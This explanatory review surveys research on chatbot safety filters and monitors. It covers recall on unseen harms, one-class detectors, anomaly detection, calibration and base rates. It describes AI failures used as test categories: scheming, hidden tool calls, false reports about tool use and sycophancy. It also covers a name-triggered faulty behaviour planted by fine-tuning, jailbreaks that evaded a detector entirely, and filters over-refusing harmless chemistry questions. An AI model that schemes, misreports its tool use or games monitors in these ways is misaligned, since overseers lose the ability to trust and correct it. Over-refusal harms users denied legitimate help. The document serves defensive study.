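Another method used a general instruction-following model, with no labelled examples, to score each conversation against written principles. With Gemma 2 9B, this caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any of the combinations with a guard. But it caught far fewer known harms, and with the other five base models it caught nothing. The scoring model occasionally gave safe conversations very bad scores, so keeping false positives at 1% required an extremely strict threshold.

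### Unfamiliar but harmless conversations

New kinds of traffic are often harmless, but an unfamiliarity score can still cause a filter to flag them. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. The Gemma 2 9B guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both. If a chatbot launched in Kenya with a filter that used the Mahalanobis distance, the filter would flag nearly all its harmless Swahili conversations, even though its measured false positive rate was 1%.

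Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis distance reduced the false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The examples presumably widened the range of activations that counted as normal in the direction where Swahili differs from English.

This works only after someone has noticed the false alarms and confirmed that the conversations are harmless. It also makes harmful Swahili look more familiar, so the filter must rely mainly on the guard's score to catch it. MOOD does not test whether that score is enough, because it contains no harmful Swahili conversations. The guard's perfect result on the harmless Swahili conversations could mean that it flags nothing in Swahili.

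### More varied training data

Companies train their filters on many more kinds of harm than Feng and colleagues did. Perhaps a filter that has seen enough different harms learns to recognise new ones. To test this, the researchers added some of the seven failures to the training data and measured recall on the others.

A gain could mean only that two of the failures are similar. The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same additional data. For the "union" result, they trained six guards, each with one additional failure, and counted the examples of the seventh failure that at least one guard flagged. For the "all-but-one" result, they trained a single guard on all six failures. Training on a failure similar to the seventh can raise both results. If the single guard does clearly better, it must have learned something from the combination of varied examples that none of the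 six guards learned from a single failure.

For Gemma 2 9B, recall on each failure was as follows:

| Unseen failure | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
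| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Varied training data helped considerably with scheming and hidden tool calls, but made little difference or was slightly worse for other failures. Most of the gain on false reports about tools came from training on a closely related failure, hidden tool calls, which alone raised recall to 28.4%. Training on any one of the other five failures left recall at or below 2.4%. With the largest Qwen guard, recall on false reports was 27.8% for the union and 7.3% for the guard trained on everything. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

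The experiment may understate the value of variety. Each of the six guards in the union is allowed a 1% false positive rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of harmless conversations, while the single guard is allowed only 1%. The average recall of 51.8% is also well above the 39.2% that the two unfamiliarity measures achieved. An operator who can obtain examples of more harms should probably do that first.

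*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a small guard tested on prompts about four randomly chosen topics that had been removed from its training data. F1 stayed at 0.99 for disinformation and hardly changed for violence (0.99 to 1.00) or fraud (0.90 to 0.89), but it fell from 0.87 to 0.62 for copyright violations. If all the copyright prompts in the test are harmful, an F1 of 0.62 corresponds to a recall of about 45%.

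The three successes are less surprising given that the training data still included a separate category for harm caused by misinformation, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech and other topics in which people clearly want to hurt someone. A request to reproduce a copyrighted book has less in common with these topics. Together with MOOD, the result suggests that filters can often detect a new harmful topic if it resembles harms in their training data, and that a long list of categories is of limited use if the new harm resembles none of them.

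### Filters trained on broader data

The MOOD experiment shows that a filter can have high recall on known harms and almost none on others. Its training set was narrow by design, so its figures don't measure how often commercial filters fail. Companies already train on jailbreaks, for example, and a filter trained on thousands of them should catch more than 46%.

Widely used guard models can have similar gaps. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests them on harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, with each task split into steps that look harmless on their own. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step. When given all the steps, Llama Guard 3 flagged the most, at 27%. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. *AgentHazard* therefore suggests that the guards may lack suitable training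 data rather than capacity.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests in finance, medicine and law that sound innocent to outsiders. One example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people about how risky the assets are. A guard that hasn't learned this meaning is unlikely to flag the request.

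To build their dataset, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about them. They turned Wikipedia articles into harmless prompts on the same subjects. Three language models from different companies assigned each text to a category, and the researchers kept only the texts that at least two models put in the same category. The training set has 56,653 items, including 19,907 about the three professions, and the test set has 2,275.

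The table gives F1 on the test set. The researchers also trained a version of their guard, ExpGuard, without the specialised examples.

| Filter | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Azure's filter | 0.141 | 0.026 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.711 | 0.842 |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 0.774 |
| ExpGuard without specialised examples | 0.853 | 0.920 |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 0.927 |

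The first two filters score very low partly because of what their policies cover. Azure's text filters are designed to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and a request to hide a haircut is none of these. A bank that relies on such a filter is still unprotected against such requests, but better training under the same policy would not fix this.

The specialised training examples explain nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard in classifying prompts. Without them, ExpGuard's F1 is only 0.009 higher than WildGuard's. The examples contribute very little in classifying answers, possibly because ExpGuard learned to treat refusals as a sign of safety. This could have happened because the harmful answers came from a model that tends to comply, while the refusals came from a model that Choi and colleagues had instructed to refuse.

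ExpGuard's own score is also inflated, because its training and test prompts come from the same process. The researchers acknowledge that real bankers and patients may phrase their requests quite differently. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. Many betting platforms forbid this, but it is not always illegal. Experts checked only the financial part of the test set. They agreed closely with the models' labels, but they were reviewing those labels rather than labelling the prompts from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

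Some guards, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more of the specialised harmful prompts after Choi and colleagues applied a jailbreak technique to them. The researchers suggest that these guards missed the harm in the original wording but recognised the form of the attack.

### Finding harms that nobody has named

Once someone has identified a missing harm, retraining a filter to catch it can be quick. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese security company Sangfor has run since March 2026. Between April and June, the company retrained it on three kinds of harm that the guard had been letting through. F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.99 for misinformation about territorial sovereignty, from 0.61 to 0.99 for misinformation that could cause physical harm, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for help with gambling.

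For each harm, staff supplied a description and at least 30 examples, and language models used these to write about 4,000 training texts. Half were harmful and half were harmless texts on the same subject. For gambling, the harmless half included texts that discourage people from betting, so the guard could not rely on flagging every mention of a casino. Recall on gambling rose from 43% to 99%, and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. A full round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

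Noticing the harm is the difficult part. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when a detector finds unusual prompts. The detector reacted to new jailbreak techniques but never to the two kinds of misinformation, because those messages looked like ordinary text. AdaptiveGuard's F1 on territorial misinformation was 0.19.

Sangfor instead looks for texts whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. An embedding model converts each text x into a vector φ(x) that represents its meaning. The novelty score is the average distance to the ten nearest training texts:

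s(x) = (1/10) · Σ ( 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) ), summed over the ten nearest x′.

The system keeps texts with a higher novelty score than 99% of the training texts get when each is compared with the rest of the training set. It groups similar texts and sends a group to human reviewers once it reaches 30 texts. The reviewers decide whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. A sudden influx of Swahili would therefore take up some of the reviewers' time, but the novelty score would not block any users.

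Most gaps in the training data come to light because a customer reports them, as when a bank notices that the filter is letting gambling requests through. Categories that a model assigns automatically are not a dependable substitute for these reports. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from lists of harms and tested whether models could recognise unsafe prompts that no longer fitted any category. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign these prompts to the remaining categories. An operator who relied on such labels might see a small rise in "fraud" and not realise that a new kind of harm had appeared.

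Sangfor requires at least 30 texts to form a group, which keeps random oddities from reaching the reviewers. This minimum works better for harms that many people attempt, because a single request for help with a new kind of weapon would not form a group.

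## Detectors trained on safe examples alone

Developers can retrain a filter on a new harm only after someone has noticed it. One-class detection models safe text alone and flags whatever looks atypical. It needs no harmful training examples or list of harms, so in principle it can catch a harm that nobody has thought of. The perplexity and Mahalanobis scores that Feng and colleagues added to their guard models work this way, but a pure one-class detector works without a guard model's estimate of harm.

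### Why many dimensions are a problem

A one-class detector typically measures how far a model's activations for a text are from its activations for safe texts. Harmless variation across thousands of activations adds up and can hide a difference in the few that matter.

Suppose a model has d activations, which vary independently across safe texts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a safe text from the mean is d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A harmful text that differs only by a shift of 5 in one activation has an average squared distance of d + 25. If d is 50, the standard deviation is 10, and a detector that uses this distance has an AUC of about 0.93. If d is 4,096, as in Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation is about 91 and the AUC falls to about 0.58. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn which activation shifts and reach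 an AUC above 0.999.

Real activations have more structure than this. Chen and colleagues, whose paper on local sparsity appeared in September 2026, try to exploit that structure.

### A detector built on sparse features

Their method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the activations at a token are roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the few concepts present. The directions may overlap slightly, so a model can represent more concepts than it has activations.

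A sparse autoencoder, which Fomin also used, tries to recover these concepts as features. Its encoder computes the features z from the activations a, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = max(0, W₁a + b₁),  â = W₂z + b₂.

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to exactly zero. For Llama 3 8B, the autoencoder has 16,384 features, and an average answer activates about 66 of them.

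Local sparsity means that similar answers mostly share the same active features. Two bread recipes might both activate features for cooking and instructions, while a geometry proof activates others. Similar answers therefore vary in relatively few ways. In the median cluster for Llama 3 8B, 22 directions account for 90% of the variation among the cluster's most frequently active features, compared with 72 across all safe answers and all features.

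The simpler of the paper's two detectors works as follows:

1. Let the guarded model answer a large set of prompts, keep only safe answers, and record the activations at the last token of each. Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 and used 80% of them to fit the detector.
2. Convert the activations into features with an autoencoder trained on safe answers.
3. Group the safe answers with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so as to minimise the squared distances from the answers to their nearest centres. Llama 3 8B has 100 clusters.
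4. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe answers and keep the most common ones, 400 for Llama 3 8B. This selection is the mask.
5. For a new answer, find the nearest centre μ using all the features. Then add up the differences from that centre over the features in the mask: s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|.
6. Flag the answer if s(x) exceeds the threshold.

If the mask keeps three features and the nearest centre has values of 4, 1 and 0, an answer with values of 1, 3 and 0 scores 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, the sum of the absolute differences. Within a cluster, harmful and safe answers commonly activated almost the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. The score therefore depends mainly on how strongly the features are active rather than on which ones are active.

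The other detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for most models, a small correction to the autoencoder. It scores an answer by how poorly the autoencoder then reconstructs that answer's activations. Both detectors work from the end of a finished answer, so they cannot stop a harmful answer halfway, as a streaming filter can.

### Comparison with a supervised probe

Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on harmful answers from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and HarmBench jailbreaks made with eight attack methods. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples. The table shows averages over the three sources for the simpler detector and the probe, with recall at a 5% false positive rate.

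| Guarded model | AUC, safe examples only | AUC, probe | Recall, safe examples only | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.982 | 28.7% | 87.6% |

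On Llama 3 8B, the detector misses more than half the harmful answers at this threshold, while the probe misses about a tenth, even though their AUCs look close. The version with learned masks raises recall to 64% on Gemma and 72% on GPT-oss but does not help on Llama. A 5% false positive rate is also far higher than most services would accept.

The comparison favours the probe, which Chen and colleagues describe as a "reference ceiling", because they report no test with a kind of harm missing from its training data. The table therefore shows what an operator loses by giving up labels for known harms. The main reason to want the detector is to catch new harms, and the table doesn't show whether it would do better than the probe on those. It could well do so, since the guards in the MOOD experiments did far worse on unseen harms than on known ones.

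In other respects the test favors the detector. Its training data includes the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen and the model's correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, which come from the same sources as the harmful test cases. The detector is trained on no harmful text, but someone first had to sort the safe answers from the harmful ones.

The researchers also chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUC, which requires harmful examples. The number of clusters mattered a great deal for Ministral, where the AUC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25, 100, 200 or 500. They have no explanation for the drop. An operator with only safe examples could not tell that 50 worked best.

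It is also unclear how much the sparse features contribute. Averaged over the five larger models, the two detectors have AUCs of 0.904 and 0.909. A Gaussian mixture, which models safe activations as a blend of bell-shaped clouds and uses no autoencoder, has 0.903, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has 0.893. Choosing the most common features separately for each cluster should help if each neighbourhood has its own small set of important features, but it lowered the average AUC to 0.790. However, removing the mask also lowered the AUC, by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, if only implicitly. This claim is hard to test because even the success of a method that makes no explicit use of sparsity would count as support.

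### Calibration with labelled examples

The detector does much worse when harmless traffic changes. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from its training data, HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense) and a set of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe answers, the simpler detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones, depending on the guarded model (16% for Llama 3 8B and 73% for Ministral). With these texts among the harmless cases, the AUC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. Values below 0.5 mean that a harmless answer usually scored higher than a harmful one.

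False alarms were unevenly spread even on familiar text. On Llama 3 8B, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe answers. The same threshold had an overall false positive rate of only 5%, but it flagged no safe answers in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe answers in another seven. A user whose questions fell into one of those seven would find the service nearly unusable.

To correct this, the researchers rescaled the scores separately in each cluster c:

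g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c.

Each cluster c has its own rescaling, whose parameters a_c and b_c are fitted by logistic regression on labelled examples. For clusters with few examples, these values stay close to those fitted on all the clusters together. Separate rescalings can move a whole cluster up or down the ranking of answers, whereas a single rescaling for all the clusters would leave the ranking unchanged. This works because half the harmful answers fell into two to nine clusters, while half the new harmless ones fell into one to three different clusters.

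With labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, the simpler detector's AUC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. On Llama 3 8B, it now flagged 1.5% of the new harmless text, and its recall rose from 14% to 91%. (The 14% is lower than the 46% in the table because it is calculated over all harmful answers together, while the table averages the recall for the three sources.) The version with learned masks had a higher AUC than the supervised probe on all six models.

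However, 1% of about 314,000 harmful answers is more than 3,000 labelled examples, and they came from the same sources as the test. After calibration, the system is partly a supervised classifier that has learned which clusters are usually harmful. With only about ten examples of each kind, the simpler detector still improved greatly, to an AUC between 0.73 and 0.89. Chen and colleagues did not test the calibrated detector on a harm absent from the labelled sample. Such a harm could fall into a cluster whose scores the calibration had lowered to stop false alarms.

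### Detecting unfamiliar jailbreaks

Several recent jailbreak detectors also treat attacks as departures from normal use, but most keep some information about harm. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that read both images and text. It measures how similar a user's message is to each concept in a bank of harmful concepts, such as "phishing attempts" and "data breaches". GPT-4o wrote 40 of these concepts for each category in a harm policy. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs learns their usual pattern of similarities, and the detector treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. The method needs no harmful examples, but it still needs a list of harms.

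JailDAM had an overall AUC of 0.955 on three collections of jailbreaks, compared with 0.851 for the next best method. But all the harmless test inputs came from a fourth dataset, MM-Vet, so a detector could score well by recognising inputs that don't resemble MM-Vet. Fomin found the same weakness in tests of supervised filters.

JailDAM also updates its concepts while in use. When an input closely matches a harmful concept, the system replaces the least-used concept with the part of the input that the existing concepts don't capture. This raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the collection. No person checks these updates, so an attacker who sent enough messages might be able to fill the concept bank with useless entries.

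*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines an autoencoder for safe inputs with training on plainly worded harmful requests, but uses no jailbreaks. A closely related paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), takes the same approach. The approach still uses labelled examples of harm, but it doesn't assume that the training data cover future attack techniques. It is a sensible compromise if attackers find new ways to disguise harmful requests more often than they find new kinds of harm to request.

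*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, a detector that models how benign prompts frame their requests and flags unusual framing. It detected jailbreaks almost as well when their goals were absent from its calibration data as when they were present. A harmful request with ordinary framing would presumably be harder to detect.

### Anomalies in how a model reaches its answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model. A model might give an answer that seems fine to its supervisors but reach it in a way they would not approve of. The detector learns what the model's activations look like on trusted examples and flags activations that differ, without assuming anything about what causes the difference.

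In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models with a known fault. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names, including Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 others, including Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out prompts with names from Bob's group, using hard questions and names not used in training.

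No detector worked for every model and task. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task had an AUC of at least 0.976 with both models, but results on other tasks were much less consistent. For questions about the populations of cities, the average AUC over all detectors was 0.909 with Mistral and 0.494 with Llama. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, the averages were 0.488 and 0.528, close to chance, although both models had learned the faulty behaviour. On three other tasks, Llama had not clearly learned it, so there was little to detect.

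The population test also shows that unrepresentative trusted examples can make even correct behaviour look new. All the trusted questions had the answer "true", whereas none of the normal test questions did. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this mismatch, but kept the task to see how the detectors would perform.

Giving the detectors unlabelled test examples as well as trusted ones raised the best average AUC from 0.852 to 0.936 for Mistral, but only from 0.762 to 0.791 for Llama. Using several detectors is unlikely to add much, because the activation-based ones mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results of two of them had a correlation of 0.97.

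One-class detectors can also learn shortcuts. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging unfamiliar names. With more names, the Mahalanobis distance did worse or no better on every task but one. Most detectors also did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. That is appropriate for a method meant to detect unusual processing, but it means an alarm is not evidence of a wrong answer. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, and that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.

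### Unusual does not mean harmful

Network security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used systems that learn normal traffic and report deviations, despite years of research on them. Most operators relied on descriptions of known attacks instead.

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to past examples than at finding something new. Training on normal network traffic alone requires a closed-world assumption, that whatever differs from the examples is an attack. But ordinary traffic varies enormously, and harmless oddities are common. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, because the alarm shows only that something is unusual and the analyst must work out whether it matters. If attacks are rare, false alarms can easily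 outnumber them.

The false alarms on new harmless text support this objection. Feng and colleagues also got false alarms on Swahili when they added the Mahalanobis distance to their guard. Chatbot traffic is probably at least as varied as network traffic, since people can ask about anything.

Chen and colleagues reply that supervised filters can also fail when harmless traffic changes, and that they depend on the harmful examples staying representative as well. This is true, but the two kinds of filter need not be equally sensitive to harmless change. The guard in the Swahili test, for example, flagged none of the conversations on its own. A one-class detector's only evidence of harm is unfamiliarity, so it is sensitive to any harmless change that alters its features.

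A more practical response is to make false alarms less disruptive, as Sangfor does by sending novel texts to reviewers instead of blocking users. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomalies to decide which cases to investigate or which training examples to discard. Chen and colleagues themselves advise against using unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones. They warn that an operator troubled by false alarms may raise the threshold so far that the detector misses real harm.

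Sommer and Paxson also recommended narrowing the task, which suits some language model services. For example, a bank's chatbot might be meant to discuss only accounts, cards and loans. The bank can collect a fairly complete set of legitimate conversations, and it may want to block even a harmless request for a poem. A general-purpose assistant isn't limited to a few topics in this way.

### Harm that looks typical

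One-class detection replaces an assumption about harms with two assumptions about safe traffic. The safe examples must cover the harmless traffic to come, and harmful cases must look different from them. The first assumption is often the easier one to meet, because safe text is much easier to collect than examples of future harms. The safe examples must also contain no harmful text. If a few hundred scam messages end up in the safe set, k-means may give them their own cluster, and similar scams will then score as typical.

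More safe data cannot make harm look unusual. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how often their fitted detector disagrees with an ideal version that knows the true distribution of safe text. Leaving aside errors in the clustering itself, the main term shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(K · s / n),

where K is the number of clusters, s is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster, and n is the number of safe examples. The total number of features matters only through a logarithm, in the number of examples needed to choose the mask. This helps explain why thousands of dimensions need not make the method impractical. But the ideal detector also flags only what is untypical, and the researchers point out that local sparsity alone cannot settle whether harmful text is.

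Many harms may not differ enough from safe examples for a detector trained only on safe examples to catch them. Even with the Mahalanobis distance added, the Gemma 2 9B guard in MOOD missed nearly all of the false reports about tools and of the insecure code.

Attackers can also make harmful requests look typical to the detector, sometimes without trying to. Chen and colleagues ran a jailbreak that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model complies. The attack had full access to the model but was not designed to evade the detector. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, and the detector flagged none of them.

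## Rare harms, ordinary traffic and the choice of threshold

Most messages to a chatbot service are harmless, so even a very accurate filter can flag far more harmless messages than harmful ones. If a service receives a million messages, 100 of them harmful, a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag about 95 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
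|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,095 messages the filter flags in the service's traffic, 95 are harmful, so its precision is about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same filter has a precision of 99.9%, because it raises one false alarm for every 950 harmful messages it catches. Its F1 is 0.97 on the balanced test set and 0.16 on the service's traffic.

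Better recall would hardly raise precision, which would still be about 9% if the filter caught all 100 harmful messages. To reach a precision of 50%, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes a large test. If a filter raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless messages, the tester can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 0.1%.

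The five missed harmful messages are much harder to find than the false alarms because they are among almost a million messages that passed. An auditor who draws from these at random has to label about 200,000 to find one on average, and about 450,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per message, labelling 200,000 takes more than 3,300 hours, while checking every flagged message takes about 18. The operator can therefore measure the filter's precision fairly quickly but has little direct evidence of its recall on real traffic.

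The number of flags doesn't reveal the base rate reliably either. If the operator knows the filter's recall and false positive rate, then

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

In the example, this gives the right answer, one in 10,000. But the estimate roughly doubles if the operator's figure for the false positive rate is too low by just 0.01 percentage points. If the true rate is 0.11% and the operator believes it is 0.10%, the filter flags about 1,195 messages, and the formula gives 205 harmful messages instead of 100.

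### Correcting a score for the base rate

Developers often train filters on data that is about half harmful. A score from such a filter greatly overstates the probability of harm in ordinary traffic, even if the filter has learned the training data perfectly. Bayes' theorem shows by how much. If π is the base rate, the odds that a text x is harmful are

p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 0 | x) = [ p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0) ] · π / (1 − π).

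The first factor measures how much more common the text is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. In prior shift this factor stays the same, so only the second needs correcting. When the base rate changes from π₀ to π₁,

new odds = old odds · [ π₁ / (1 − π₁) ] / [ π₀ / (1 − π₀) ].

A base rate of one half corresponds to odds of 1, and a base rate of one in 10,000 to odds of 1/9,999. The correction therefore divides the odds by 9,999:

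| Score at a base rate of one half | Corrected score at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 |

A message that scored 0.99 on the balanced data has less than a 1% chance of being harmful in the service's traffic.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it cannot make the filter better at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. An operator who sets the threshold by the false positive rate will flag the same messages with or without the correction. The correction matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for example to decide whether a flag justifies suspending an account.

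The correction is also very sensitive to small errors in scores near 1. Raising a score from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the corrected chance of harm from 9% to 50%.

### Calibration

A filter is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking, which is how well the scores place harmful texts above harmless ones. A filter that gives every message in the example a score of 0.0001, the actual share of harmful messages, is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

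A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts texts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of texts that are harmful:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | share harmful in bin b − average score in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and n is the total.

When harm is rare, this average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that the 1,095 flagged messages in the example have an average score of 0.9, though only 9% of them are harmful, and that the scores of all other messages are exactly right. The flagged messages make up about 0.1% of the traffic, so the calibration error is only about 0.0009, even though the filter overstates the risk of flagged messages about tenfold. To find out how likely a flagged message is to be harmful, testers have to measure calibration separately among high-scoring messages.

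IBM's small classifiers for detecting various harms were often poorly calibrated. Achintalwar and colleagues found that they made confident mistakes on styles of text missing from their training data, and that several mostly erred by labelling harmless text as harmful. The researchers tried averaging the predictions of several detectors, among other remedies.

A simpler remedy is to use labelled examples held back from training to choose one pair of numbers that rescales the scores of all texts, rather than a pair for each cluster as Chen and colleagues did. This needs little data, but it adjusts all texts with the same score equally, so it cannot correct a filter that is overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about slang. The correction also works only for traffic like the held-back examples.

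### Thresholds set on other people's conversations

An operator who sets the threshold by a refusal rate doesn't need calibrated scores, but does need traffic on which to measure that rate. A new service has no traffic before launch, so the operator needs a substitute, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they used WildChat.

To apply their limit of 0.1% to 10,000 conversations, the operator scores them all and sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it. The threshold then depends on very few conversations, so even if the stand-in perfectly represents the service's traffic, the share refused after launch could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. A larger sample narrows this range but doesn't correct for differences between the stand-in and the real traffic.

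The 2025 system increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use. The 2026 system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. An earlier prototype of the 2025 system refused substantially more because Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first.

The 2025 figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it corresponds to about 19 extra refusals. It counts refusals beyond those the model made by itself, whereas the 2026 figure is the share of traffic that the filter flagged. Since the 0.1% target on WildChat applied to earlier test systems, the three numbers can't be used to judge how well WildChat predicts refusals in production.

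A filter's refusal rate limits its possible false positive rate and precision, even if nobody labels the refused conversations. If a filter refuses a share f of all conversations and a share π of all conversations are harmful, its false positive rate is at most f / (1 − π), which is close to f when harm is rare. Its precision is at most π / f, because it cannot catch more harmful conversations than there are. With one harmful conversation in 10,000, a filter that refuses 0.38% has a precision of at most 2.6%, and one that refuses 0.05% has a precision of at most 20%. Serious attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction are probably much rarer than one in 10,000, in which case nearly all the refused conversations are harmless.

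The refusal rate for a particular group of users can also differ greatly from the average. The 2025 system wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in one test. If such questions made up 1% of a service's traffic, they would add 0.26 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Chemists would find the service hard to use, even though most users would notice no difference.

### Two filters that flagged too much harmless text

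The false positive rate is an average over all kinds of harmless messages, so it changes when the mix changes. Suppose 2% of the harmless messages in the million-message example are of a kind that the filter flags 30% of the time, and it still flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter then raises about 7,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 9% to 1.3%.

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, illustrate this problem with a self-harm detector. Developers often train such filters on human-written text, such as social media posts. The filters do reasonably well on benchmarks from the same domain, but in deployment they block so many harmless requests that they are almost unusable.

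Zhang and Ren suspected two causes. The first is that the benchmark covers a limited range of subjects, while chatbot users can write about anything. A dataset of posts about mental health may contain harmless posts about exams and break-ups but few recipes or computer programs, so a filter trained on it may not learn to give those a low score. The second is that the filter learned from people's writing but is applied to text written by a language model. A chatbot's careful advice on coping with grief, for example, may share much of its vocabulary with posts about self-harm.

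Training on harmless texts about other subjects should help with the first cause, and training on harmless texts written by language models should help with the second. Zhang and Ren tested possible remedies in five experiments and found that each remedy had advantages and disadvantages.

IBM had a similar experience with its detector for implicit hate, meaning hatred expressed without openly hateful words. When the company tried the detector in an internal laboratory where more than 25,000 employees could experiment with language models, users found that it often flagged harmless text. Achintalwar and colleagues (2024) connected this to the detector's overconfidence.

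They looked for the causes by asking several language models provocative questions and comparing how the detectors and human or AI judges rated the answers. The detectors had trouble with long answers, because most of the training texts were short. They also did worse on the intricate, evasive answers that heavily safety-trained models tend to give. For example, a long answer explaining why a stereotype is wrong may mention the stereotype many times.

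To reduce the false alarms, the team generated more training examples with language models and added harmless news headlines that it had already used to train another detector. It called the early results from the headlines promising. The headlines probably helped by widening the range of harmless subjects. Because they are short and written by people, they seem less suited to fixing mistakes on a chatbot's long answers.

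### Letting the filter abstain

The option of returning both labels, which IBM gave its implicit-hate detector, comes from a method called conformal prediction. It replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Take n labelled texts that played no part in training.
2. For each text, calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. A high score means that the filter was badly wrong.
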